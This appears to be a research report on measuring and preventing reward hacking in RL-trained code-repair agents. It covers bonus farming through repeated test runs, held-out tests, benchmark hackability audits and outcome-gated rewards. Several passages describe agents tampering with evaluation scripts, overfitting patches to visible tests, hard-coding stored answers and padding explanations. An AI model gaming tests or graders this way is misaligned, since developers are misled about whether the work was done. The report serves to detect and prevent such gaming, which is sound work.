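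Another of their measures, the "unproductive tail", counts the actions after an agent's last productive step. A passing test counts as productive, so an agent that fixes a bug and then reruns the passing tests up to the cap has a tail of zero. This definition is sensible for agents in ordinary use, but it would hide the repeated testing that a bonus for test runs encourages.

Counting test runs with no edit between them comes closer to measuring bonus farming, but such runs can also have legitimate causes. The agent may run a different test file, retry after installing a missing package, or check whether a test fails at random. The count also misses farming when the agent makes meaningless edits between test runs.

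The count also relies on recognising every edit. In Badertdinov and Golubev's data, GPT-5.6 Sol made 72.1% of its recognised edits through short Python scripts, not an edit command. A developer who looked only for the edit command would miss them and conclude that the agent kept testing unchanged code. The labels from Badertdinov and Golubev's parser matched those from a panel of six language models 82.4% of the time for the main action, but only 68.8% of the time for the type of file change.

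Transition counts record which action follows which. The sequences "edit, test, edit, test" and "edit, edit, test, test" contain the same actions, but only the second has one test run directly after another. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, compared four-action sequences in 120 attempts by three agents. Successful attempts mixed exploring, explaining, fixing and testing. Failed ones tended to repeat the same action without following up, or to produce one fix after another without testing between them. The counts depend heavily on how actions are categorized. If every shell command has the same label, a careful cycle of reading, editing and testing through the shell looks like one action repeated.

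The entropy of the action log measures how evenly an agent uses its types of action. This differs from policy entropy. For example, an agent that always follows the same varied routine has zero policy entropy, but its action log has high entropy.

Badertdinov and Golubev divide the entropy of an agent's action log by the logarithm of the number of action types the agent used. An agent that only alternates edits and test runs therefore scores 1, the maximum, while an agent that spends 40% of its actions reading and 20% each on searching, editing and testing scores 0.96. Dividing instead by the logarithm of ten, the fixed number of categories they use when comparing programming languages, would give 0.30 and 0.58, which more sensibly ranks the agent with more varied actions higher.

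The more of these statistics a developer computes, the more likely one is to change by chance. Badertdinov and Golubev split repeated attempts by the same agent in half and compared the halves on six measures. At least one measure differed in 30.5% of the splits, and three or more differed in 0.8%.

### Separate curves for each reward component

Separate curves for the step bonuses and the outcome reward, like those of Sun and colleagues, can mislead too. The total for a bonus rises whenever episodes get longer, so the developer should also plot the average bonus per step. If a gate withholds some bonuses, the developer should plot the amounts before and after the gate. GRPO can magnify even a tiny bonus when every attempt in a group fails, so it helps to compute how much of the difference in reward within each group comes from the bonus.

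### Testing loops without a testing bonus

Agents can get stuck in testing loops even when they aren't rewarded for testing. Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, first on successful attempts by two stronger models and then with a variant of GRPO. The reward was 1 if the submitted patch passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. Early in RL, the model sometimes wrote and revised unit tests repeatedly without submitting a patch. About 20% of attempts ran out of turns, tokens or time and received a reward of 0. The average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed.

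Song and colleagues then graded the patches these attempts left and found that 24.3% solved the issue. Since 20% of attempts were cut off, roughly one attempt in twenty contained a correct repair but received a reward of 0.

The action counts alone would look much like those in Wheeler and Lofwall's collapse, with many tests, few submissions and many episodes at the cap. But the loops earned no reward, so the agent was not farming a bonus. Song and colleagues attribute the loops to underconfidence, which led the model to keep checking finished work, and to tests so strict that the model's own patches could not pass them, but they do not test this explanation separately. The fine-tuning data may also have contributed, because it excluded attempts longer than 100 turns and so had no examples of finishing a very long one.

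Their remedy was to submit the current code automatically when an attempt hit a limit and to pay half the usual reward if it passed:

$$R = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the agent submits} \\ 0.5\,r & \text{if a limit ends the attempt} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a working patch and 0 otherwise. An agent that could submit now with success probability $p$ gains by running into the limit only if the extra work raises that probability above $2p$. At $p = 0.6$ this is impossible, so a fairly confident agent should submit. At $p = 0.1$, further work can pay even if it uses up the budget.

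With this reward, training was stable, and the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that the model solved rose from 57.8% before RL to 61.4% after. Excluding cut-off attempts from the training update instead led to another collapse. Song and colleagues also had the environment report the number of turns left after each step, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement.

The improved model's attempts averaged about 111 turns, compared with 94 before RL, and it made more edits and ran more shell commands. Song and colleagues interpret this as more active debugging, although shell commands do much besides run tests. Longer attempts coincided with more solved issues here, whereas in Sun and colleagues' runs the model used up its turns and solved nothing.

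Automatic submission would need care in a system that also rewards test runs, because it reduces the penalty for farming that reward. An agent that has fixed the bug could keep testing up to the limit and lose only half of the outcome reward instead of all of it.

### How much testing is normal

Some of the best repair agents test as heavily as Wheeler and Lofwall's shaped controllers did. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, studied 9,374 attempts by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The agent with the largest share of validation steps (39.3%) also solved the most issues (79.2%). The comparison is rough because their validation category includes scripts that reproduce the bug as well as test runs, but a share of 31% would not stand out.

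Across the 19 agents, those that used a larger share of their steps for validation tended to solve more issues (ρ = 0.50). This doesn't show that more testing would help any particular agent, because stronger models may both test more and write better patches. One agent solved 78% of the issues while using only 0.1% of its steps for validation.

Episode length is just as hard to interpret. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed attempts were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same pattern for every agent they studied. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful attempts were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones. Agents take longer on hard tasks and also fail more of them, which explains much of why each agent's failed attempts are longer. A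 developer who compares two checkpoints should therefore use the same tasks for both.

Agents that write tests more often do not necessarily solve more issues. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined six models on 500 issues in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. GPT-5.2 created new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. When agents wrote test files, they ran them an average of 6.45 times on issues they failed to solve and 4.82 times on issues they solved. Frequent testing may be a sign that an agent is struggling, since an agent with a working patch has less reason to test again.

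Chen and colleagues also used the prompt to change how much the agents wrote tests. Asking GPT-5.2 to write tests made it start writing them on 93.2% of the issues, but it solved 359 issues with either prompt, gaining 27 and losing 27 others. Asking Kimi K2 Thinking not to write tests cut its input tokens by 49.0%, and it solved 13 fewer issues. None of the differences in solved issues was statistically significant, but the interval for Kimi ran from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so a real loss remains possible. The experiment concerned only new test files, and the agents could still run existing tests or check the code in other ways.

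The kind of test probably matters more than the number. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) reports that in successful attempts, one widely used agent built or found a script that reproduced the fault before it edited anything, while failed attempts often relied on superficial tests that did not reproduce it. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) describes a tool that selects a small set of relevant existing tests. Two agents given these tests solved a larger share of issues and took fewer steps.

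The evidence on when agents write tests is mixed. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) summarises earlier work by Ceka and colleagues, who found that writing tests early correlates strongly with success. In Chen and colleagues' data, the first test file appeared slightly earlier in failed attempts (37% of the way through) than in successful ones (41%).

A count of new tests can also overstate how much checking an agent does. The five models whose test files Chen and colleagues analysed wrote more statements that print a value than assertions, which check a value automatically. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements and five assertions per solved issue. Printing values is a normal way to investigate a bug, but a reward for every new test file that runs would also reward files that check nothing.

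### Reviewing behaviour during training

Some developers have an automated reviewer read whole attempts instead of relying on counts. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team did this for a model that trained on repair tasks. The table gives the share of attempts in which the reviewer found each suspicious behaviour, and how often those attempts passed the tests. The pass rate over all attempts was 60.0%.

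| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing the patch with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation scripts | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with what the tests expect | 3.7% | 47.3% |

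Only the two behaviours that involve finding an existing fix were associated with a higher pass rate. Tampering with the evaluation scripts is illegitimate, but attempts that included it passed much less often than average, perhaps because the agent tampered when it could not solve the task. A behaviour can therefore be illegitimate even if it correlates negatively with success, and the positive correlation for validation does not prove that testing helps.

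The Qwen Team then built a monitor that checked each attempt for known patterns, such as opening the original fix on GitHub, and penalised the tokens involved. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer read a sample of new attempts, looked for shortcuts the monitor had missed, and added recurring ones to the known patterns.

Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed without triggering the monitor was 40.2% without monitored training and 60.5% with it. Adding the attempts that passed through a flagged shortcut gives raw pass rates of 68.8% and 61.1%. By raw pass rate alone, the model trained without monitoring looks better, even though it cheated more. The same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so the improvement would look too large if the model had learned shortcuts that the monitor could not recognise. The regular reviews reduce that risk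 but can't rule it out.

The seven behaviours do not include repeated testing, and the sampling rule would probably miss it. The reviewer gave priority to attempts that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and an agent that keeps rerunning tests for reward and never submits does neither. To catch it, the reviewer would also have to sample unsuccessful attempts with high step rewards. A fixed penalty for rerunning tests on unchanged code would be easy to add, but it would also penalise an agent for checking whether a test fails at random.

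### Separating farming from diligence

Evidence of farming has to connect the extra testing to the bonus. The most useful comparison is with a policy trained from the same model on the same tasks, with the same cap but no bonus. If that policy tests just as much, the outcome reward or the starting model is enough to explain the testing. Records from several points in training show whether testing rose as the policy collected more of the bonus, or was already high at the start. Removing the bonus then shows whether the behaviour depends on it.

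Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, provide a good model for such a test, although their agents answered questions instead of repairing code. In training, they attached a tag resembling a web-index entry to factual questions, which usually required a search, and left it off mathematics problems. On one held-out set of mathematics problems, the trained agent searched 40.1% of the time with the tag and 0.9% without it. A comparison agent trained without the tag searched 1.5% of the time with it and 0.1% without it. The comparison agent rules out the possibility that the tag prompts searches without this training, and testing the same problems with and without the tag isolates its effect.

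A bonus is harder to remove than a tag because the agent doesn't see it in the prompt. The developer has to change the reward and train again. The existing studies meet these standards unevenly:

| Study | Comparison without the bonus | Records over training | Bonus removed or withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeler and Lofwall | yes | pass rates throughout, action counts only at the end | no, they only narrowed the bonus for test runs |
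| Sun and colleagues | nearly, one run whose bonuses almost never paid | yes | yes, withheld from failed attempts |
| Zhao and colleagues | yes | yes | yes, phased out during training |
| Song and colleagues | the reward had no bonus | yes | no bonus to remove |

Zhao and colleagues have all three kinds of evidence, but their agents edited film trailers rather than repairing code. Sun and colleagues come closest among the code-repair studies, but their bonuses rewarded any valid tool call, not just verification. Wheeler and Lofwall are the only ones in the table who rewarded verification specifically, but they did not remove those bonuses. The observational studies of repair agents compare finished systems or prompts, so they can show how much agents usually test but not whether a bonus caused the testing.

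Removing the bonus partway through a run can also give a false negative. If the agent has stopped submitting and unsubmitted code earns 0, GRPO has no signal to learn from, so the agent would keep testing even though the bonus had caused the habit. Restarting from a checkpoint that still submits, or grading the code automatically at the cap, avoids this problem.

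## What held-out evaluation reveals and what it misses

Action counts describe what an agent does, but a developer also needs to know whether its repairs work. The training reward doesn't measure this reliably, because it may include bonuses and because the agent may have learned to satisfy only the tests used to compute it. Developers therefore keep some material out of training and use it only for evaluation, and their choice of material determines which failures they can find.

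### Four kinds of check

Suppose the web shop's visible tests cover 20 and 21 items, and the agent's patch returns the right number of pages for those two inputs and the old wrong number for everything else. A held-out test with 35 items would catch this. Held-out tests are for problems the agent has trained on, and they expose patches that fit only the visible tests.

Held-out problems are whole tasks kept out of training. They expose a policy that has memorised fixes for its training tasks and cannot repair anything else. They don't necessarily expose overfitting to visible tests, because a policy that has learned to special-case the tests it can see may do the same on a new problem.

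Developers usually evaluate on their held-out problems many times while choosing settings and checkpoints, so the version they choose tends to suit those problems. A final set that nobody uses until development is over shows how much of the score came from this selection. A different measure of success, such as human review or comparison with the official fix, can expose faults that every test in the suite misses.

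| Check | Kept back | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | some tests of a training problem | patches that fit only the visible tests |
| Held-out problems | whole tasks | skill limited to the training tasks |
| Final set | tasks nobody consults during development | scores inflated by choosing settings and checkpoints |
| Different measure | a separate judgement of the patch | faults that all the tests miss |

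A developer can detect bonus farming without any of these checks by excluding the bonuses when measuring repair success, even on training problems with visible tests. Held-out problems don't help if the score still includes the bonuses, because an agent can farm bonuses on new problems too.

Exploits of the grader can also carry over to new problems. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on repositories whose graders had known weaknesses. They first fine-tuned the model on 8,000 honest attempts and 3,000 that exploited a grader, then ran 160 steps of GRPO. They evaluated the model from the run without countermeasures on 120 held-out tasks, with eight attempts at each, and a separate auditor checked whether each attempt had actually solved the task.

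The model truly solved the task in 9.1% of attempts before RL and 9.5% after. The share of attempts that passed the visible tests without solving the task rose from zero to 83.0%. If the correct solutions also passed the visible tests, a developer who relied on those tests would have seen success on held-out problems rise from about 9% to more than 90%. The share of tasks truly solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 24.2% to 21.7%, a change within the margin of error.

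### Overfitting in automated program repair

Researchers in automated program repair encountered this problem before anyone trained language models to repair code. Their programs generated many candidate edits and kept those that passed the supplied tests. Qi and others (2015) and Smith and others (2015) reported that these patches could still fail independent tests.

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes an early example from GenProg, a repair system that evolves programs. Its task was to sort a list, but the developers checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list. Testing the program on more lists would not have exposed the problem, since an empty list is always in order. The developers needed to check another property, such as whether the output contained the same items as the input.

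Since then, researchers have strengthened test sets mainly by adding tests. EvalPlus extended MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, from about three tests per task to about 105, according to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) lists several projects that generate extra tests for repairs to whole repositories, including one that keeps a new test only if the official fix passes it.

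Without that filter, an evaluation would count some correct repairs as failures. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the official fix. OpenAI found the same kind of error in SWE-bench Verified, where at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

A benchmark's tests can still accept wrong patches after careful manual work. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2, another repair benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours on it and repaired or retired 480 of 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 of the remaining tasks and found 23 whose tests accepted a wrong patch. For each of the 23, Rajan's pipeline produced a new test that the official fix passed and the wrong patch failed.

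### How well held-out tests detect cheating

Gabor and colleagues compared held-out tests with other ways of detecting reward hacking. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the test files. They held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten tests per problem. They also checked whether the agents had changed the test files and asked language models to judge the final code. People then reviewed the suspicious cases.

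Across the three agents, 14 submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were reward hacks and three were heuristics, which handle some inputs properly and return a guess for the rest. The other four were honest solutions that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. Three more heuristic solutions passed every test, including the held-out ones.

The language-model judges did better. On problems with clear instructions and sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of reward hacking in the work of two agents. Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added little to a good judge but could serve as a low-compute first filter.

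The comparison somewhat favors the judges. People reviewed only 27 submissions closely, and the study counted the rest as honest after spot checks, so a hack that escaped every detector would seldom count as a miss. The held-out tests were also a random sample from the original suite, so they had the same gaps in coverage. Judging short contest solutions is probably easier than judging changes to a large repository, and Gabor and colleagues cite other work in which judges did much worse on repository tasks.

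Held-out tests can find more if they differ in kind from the visible ones. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 programs from written specifications. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the held-out tests combined features that the specification already required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows in separate queries, and a held-out test would do both in one query. One agent's database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

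Most agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, so only the held-out tests separated good programs from bad. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and held-out scores rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, but size was a rough predictor, with an R² of 0.21.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the difference between visible and held-out scores a "reward hacking gap", but that name is too broad. They found few deliberate exploits, and many programs had parts that did not work together. A C compiler that Claude wrote under human supervision showed a difference of 14.5 points, although nobody had developed it against SpecBench's visible tests. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs. A lower held-out score is evidence that a program works in fewer cases than its visible score implies, but someone has to read the code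 to find out why.

The same team's earlier paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, studied agents that repeatedly improve a program. Over 100 steps, each agent proposed edits, ran a public evaluation and built on the most promising versions. The underlying models did not change. In one group of tasks, the agents tried to write faster GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. The public score measured the kernel alone, and the private score measured the training speed of a complete model that used it.

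The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private one did not. By this rule, 73.8% of the kernel results and 46.8% of the results on ten algorithm-design tasks were hacks. On the kernel tasks, the public success rate exceeded the private one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

These rates probably include some real improvements that the rule mislabels as hacks. For example, if a kernel takes up 2% of a model's training time, making it 1.25 times as fast saves 0.4% of the total, which ordinary variation in timing could hide completely. Longer searches would produce more of these small improvements, so the growth over 100 steps is not firm evidence of exploitation either.

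*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports the opposite trend. It follows successive versions of an agent that differ in their software scaffolding and were selected by a numerical score. Later versions hacked less often on 38 held-out kernel cases. The two results are compatible because the earlier one concerns a fixed agent that searches longer on a single task, while this one concerns successive agents on new tasks.

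### Auditing the tests themselves

Rajan asked how often a benchmark's tests would accept a wrong patch. Rajan gave a language model the issue, the relevant tests and up to 30 lines of the official fix, and asked it to write a patch that passed the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the official fix on the same new inputs. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the official fix on any of these inputs.

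With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%) were hackable. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate averaged 57.8% over three runs. The rate fell to 32.0% when the attacker could not see the official fix. The hackability rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests. On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, between two and four of the 16 usable tasks were hackable; missing records prevented an exact count.

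An earlier version of the audit reported that 28.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tested were hackable. Comparing the patches with the official fixes showed that in three of those 14 tasks, the supposed exploit was the official fix. The stronger attacker could not see the official fix, but still wrote it in 31% of its passing patches. For a small bug, repairing it may be the easiest way to pass the tests.

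A patch can behave differently from the official fix and still be correct. Rajan also examined 873 passing attempts that other researchers had used to train a repair model. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the official fix on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the issue described. A language model then reviewed the latter group and classified 60 attempts (6.9% of the 873) as wrong fixes. A similar check on R2E-Gym's training attempts gave 5.4%. No person reviewed these verdicts, and two further model reviews of the first collection only partly agreed with the original review.

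The share of hackable tasks is also a poor guide to how often models submit wrong patches in practice. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Rajan found that 9 of 112 tasks were hackable, but only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models were confirmed wrong. Twelve is a minimum, because the new inputs may have missed some faults, but the rate is much lower than the attack results alone might suggest.

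### Whether weak tests spoil the training

Zhang tested whether training on weak tests damages a model, and preregistered the main analysis, fixing it before collecting the data. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds. One set of runs used MBPP's original tests for reward and the other used the much larger set of EvalPlus tests, with everything else the same. Zhang then scored both sets of runs on held-out tasks with EvalPlus tests.

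The runs with stronger tests finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead of those with weak tests. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. The weak tests still inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests and found real bugs in about 48% of them. Some of the others failed because of artefacts of the tests, so even the stronger suite was an imperfect standard.

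The wrong programs seem to have been ordinary mistakes that the original tests missed. The untrained model made the same errors, and rewarded failures did not become more common during training. Two other small models gave broadly similar results, and rewarded failures declined in one of them. These runs cannot rule out that larger models, or models trained for longer, could learn to exploit weak tests.

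Lu and colleagues' model behaved very differently, perhaps because it had seen thousands of grader exploits before RL and because many of the graders shared weaknesses that let one method earn reward on many tasks. By contrast, exploiting an ordinary mistake in one MBPP task is unlikely to earn reward on another.

A difference between training reward and true success is easier to interpret when tracked over training. A difference that is present from the first step and stays constant probably means the tests are too weak, while one that grows may mean the policy is learning to exploit them.

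### Measuring every rollout exactly

Most studies can only estimate true success, because their most reliable measure is another set of tests or a reviewer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate true success. A model had to explain why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, with 124,416 possible combinations. The program could try every combination and work out exactly which features determined the decision.

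Arunkumar and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model against several flawed versions of a true reward, and recorded the true reward for every rollout. The true reward was an F1 score comparing the features in the model's explanation with the correct ones, with small deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

One flawed reward depended only on whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalize irrelevant features, so the model padded its explanations with them. The flawed reward reached 0.940 on held-out cases, while the true reward fell from 0.731 before RL to 0.667 after. Training on the true reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871. In one padded explanation, the model cited eight features when three determined the decision, which gives an F1 of about 0.55 if those three are the only relevant ones.

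Another flawed reward checked only whether the model stated the right decision. The model almost always did, so the reward reached its maximum within a few steps. In 137 of 150 training steps, every attempt in the group received the same reward, so GRPO had no training signal. The true reward ended at 0.714.

The final scores of 0.667 and 0.714 are similar, but the training failed in different ways. In one case, the model learned to exploit the reward by padding its explanations. In the other, the reward saturated and stopped providing a useful training signal. Records of individual rollouts show the difference, because the number of cited features rose only under rewards that ignored padding. Word count did not stand out, so a developer who tracked only answer length would have missed the exploit.

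This task differs greatly from code repair, where no program can list every correct patch. Developers can still measure bonus farming in each attempt, because the training system already computes the bonuses and the outcome reward.

### What a zero can mean

A held-out success rate of zero does not show why the agent failed. The agent may have submitted wrong patches, or it may never have submitted anything. It may also fail only when it always takes its most probable action, which could explain the 0.000 that the small controllers scored after training with verification bonuses. A developer can distinguish these cases by grading the code left at the step cap and by repeating the evaluation with sampled actions.

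| Cause of the zero | Submission rate | After grading code at the cap | After sampling the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches | high | still zero | near zero |
| Working repairs left unsubmitted | low | rises | may rise if sampling leads to submissions |
| No working repairs and no submissions | low | still zero | near zero |
| Failure only under deterministic choice | usually low | usually still zero | rises |

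Grading the patches from attempts cut off at the cap can change the score a lot. When Song and colleagues did this for a repair agent, about a quarter of those patches worked. The developer should still report the scores with and without these patches separately, because an agent that cannot decide when to submit is less useful than one that can. Sun and colleagues' gate raised the submission rate without getting more issues solved, so that rate cannot replace either score.

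An agent can be evaluated with sampled actions, which shows the behaviour that RL rewarded, or with deterministic ones, which shows what users will get if the developer deploys it that way. Sampled evaluation needs several attempts at each problem, because a single attempt may succeed or fail by chance.

A protocol that covers these possibilities could run as follows:

1. Before training, divide the problems into a training set, a development set and a final set. For every problem, keep back some tests that the agent cannot see and that never affect its reward.
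2. At regular intervals, evaluate the policy on a fixed sample of training problems and on the development set. Grade with both the visible and the held-out tests, and leave out all bonuses.
3. Grade the code when the agent submits it, or when the episode reaches the cap. Record which of these ended the episode and whether the agent changed the code.
4. Evaluate once with the most probable actions and several times with sampled ones.
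5. Run a sample of the passing patches and the official fixes on new inputs, and have a person read the patches that behave differently.
6. Decide in advance how to choose the final checkpoint, and use the final set once, after making that choice.

The success rates from the second step belong on the same plot as the separate reward curves. If total reward rises while success falls even on the visible tests of the training problems, the bonuses are the first thing to suspect. If scores rise on the visible tests but not on held-out tests of the same problems, the agent is probably fitting its patches to the visible tests. If scores on both kinds of test improve for the training problems but not for the development set, the agent has probably overfit to the training problems.

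The protocol takes more compute than measuring a single pass rate, mostly because of the repeated attempts. Developers can limit the extra compute by comparing deterministic and sampled outputs at only a few checkpoints, including one from before any collapse. Grading the final code adds little compute because it needs no further calls to the model.

### Choosing a checkpoint and reading a small sample

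Selecting checkpoints by a score can favour the wrong behaviour even if that score is never used in training. In one SpecBench run, an agent wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It later wrote a program that recognised the visible tests and returned stored answers. This second program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected by visible score, so it kept the second program.

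Selection also inflates honest scores. Suppose a policy solves 78% of problems at every one of ten checkpoints, and the developer tests each checkpoint on ten problems. The chance that a given checkpoint solves all ten is 0.78¹⁰, or about 8%. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten checkpoints gets a perfect score is

$$1 - (1 - 0.78^{10})^{10} \approx 0.58$$

The developer would then probably see a score of 100% from a policy that hasn't improved. In practice, checkpoints are usually tested on the same ten problems, so their scores are correlated and the effect is smaller. Evaluating the chosen checkpoint on fresh problems removes this source of inflation.

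Small sets are uncertain even without selection. Suppose an agent solves 23 of 29 problems, the size of the evaluation set for the small controllers. The observed rate is $\hat p$ = 23/29, or 0.793. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works reasonably well for small samples, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

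With $n$ = 29 and $z$ = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the centre is 0.759 and the margin is 0.143, so the agent's true success rate on similar problems could be anywhere from about 62% to 90%. Reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points between two reward designs, starting from a rate of 78%, would take about a thousand problems per design if each were tested on a separate sample. Testing both designs on the same problems usually takes fewer.

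For an agent that solves none of the 29 problems, the same formula gives an interval from 0 to about 12%. Resampling five training seeds that all scored zero gives an interval of 0.000 to 0.000, because resampling identical scores can only return the same score. This resampling also ignores the choice of problems. Finding out how well the result holds for other bugs would require more problems, since more seeds would show only whether the training result is repeatable.

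## Tests of reward designs meant to prevent the exploit

If step rewards are harming repair, a designer can drop them and train on the outcome alone, but the agent then learns nothing from hard tasks on which every attempt fails. Several teams have tried to keep some process reward and make it harder to exploit. Some withhold it from failed attempts or limit its size, and one uses the process signal only outside the reward. Not all of their experiments involve code repair.

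### Outcome gating

In *ReCode*, first released in 2025 as *Posterior-GRPO*, Fan and colleagues trained a language model to write out its reasoning and then a program. A separate model scores the reasoning from 0 to 1, and attempt $i$ receives

$$R_i = R_i^{\text{fmt}} + R_i^{\text{out}} + \mathbb{1}[R_i^{\text{out}} = 1]\; R_i^{\text{proc}}$$

Here $R^{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 for the right format, $R^{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the program passes all the tests, and $R^{\text{proc}}$ is the reasoning score. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a passing program and 0 otherwise, so a program that fails any test gets no credit for its reasoning.

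Without the gate, a well-formatted wrong program with a perfect reasoning score would get a reward of 2, the same as a correct program with the lowest reasoning score. The gate limits the wrong program's reward to 1.

Fan and colleagues compared the gate with plain addition and with a softer version that multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed. Over 500 training steps, both alternatives did worse than the gate on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and plain addition did worst. The reasoning score rose sharply under plain addition, but under the gate it rose gradually while performance improved.

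In the full runs, the model's average over several benchmarks was 50.4% before RL, 54.9% after training on outcome and format, and 58.5% with the gated score added. The LiveCodeBench percentages are consistent with the outcome-only model solving 39 of 166 problems and the gated model solving 46. Each model solved seven of the 72 hard problems, so the gain came entirely from easy and medium ones.

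A gate would be expected to produce this pattern. When every attempt at a task fails, none of them gets process reward and GRPO has nothing to learn from. The process reward also has no effect when only one attempt succeeds. If one attempt in four succeeds and earns an extra $c$ for its reasoning, the rewards are $1+c$, 0, 0 and 0, leaving out the format reward, which is the same for all four. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor $1+c$, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 whatever its reasoning score.

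The gated score therefore affects the update only when at least two attempts succeed. With eight attempts per task, this happens in about 19% of groups if the agent succeeds 10% of the time and in about 1% if it succeeds 2% of the time, so a gate mainly refines behaviour on tasks the agent can already do.

A graded outcome reward can fill part of this gap, since it penalizes near misses less than worse failures. Fan and colleagues tried one that gave 1 for passing all the tests, −0.3 for failing some, −0.6 for a crash and −1 for code that would not compile. After 400 steps, the model solved 40 of the 166 problems with this reward, 42 with the gated reasoning score, and 45 with both. On the hard problems, however, the model trained with both solved only five, the same number as the untrained model.

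A gate also does not stop padding. With a gated bonus of 0.1 for every test run, the agent in the web-shop example would still do best to fix the fault and spend its spare steps on test runs. The reasoning score can't accumulate this way because each attempt gets a single number no higher than 1, and the gated model produced 23.4% fewer tokens than the outcome-only one. Since the gate relies on the visible tests, a patch that passes them without fixing the fault also earns the process reward.

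### A gate that ended tool use

Outcome gating backfired for agents that answer questions about images. In *FaithEyes*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained agents that can write code to crop, enlarge or rotate a picture before answering. Giving a bonus for using this tool only when the answer was correct led the agent to write code that failed to run up to 18% of the time during training, and eventually to avoid the tool altogether.

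A possible explanation is that a gate makes the bonus smallest where the agent is least competent. Suppose the agent answers correctly 60% of the time without the tool and 50% of the time with it, because its early code is clumsy. It earns 1 for a correct answer and an average of 0.16 for its tool use. Without a gate, using the tool earns an average of 0.50 + 0.16 = 0.66, more than the 0.60 for answering directly. With a gate, it earns only 0.50 × 1.16 = 0.58 (assuming that tool quality and correctness are independent), so the agent learns to avoid the tool before it has learned to use it well. The same could happen to an agent learning to write tests that reproduce a fault.

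Wang, Xing and colleagues replaced the gate with a ratio:

$$r_{\text{tool}} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{fail}} + n_{\text{unhelpful}}}{n_{\text{tool}}}$$

where $n_{\text{tool}}$ is the number of tool calls, $n_{\text{fail}}$ the number that failed or returned nothing, and $n_{\text{unhelpful}}$ the number that a judge considered unhelpful. They gave this term a weight of 0.2, against 1 for a correct answer. An agent can't increase the ratio by making many calls. When they varied the weight from 0.1 to 0.8, the agent kept making about one call per question. Accuracy was best at 0.2 and declined at higher weights.

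They also trained without scaling the bonus by the ratio. On one set of high-resolution images, 53.1% of the correct answers for which the agent had used the tool had at least one helpful image when the bonus was scaled, compared with 9.8% when it was not. Average accuracy changed by only about one percentage point.

The judge is the same model that makes the calls, which could make it lenient. Replacing the judge with a much larger model hardly changed accuracy and raised the share of helpful images by only two or three points, so leniency was probably not a major problem.

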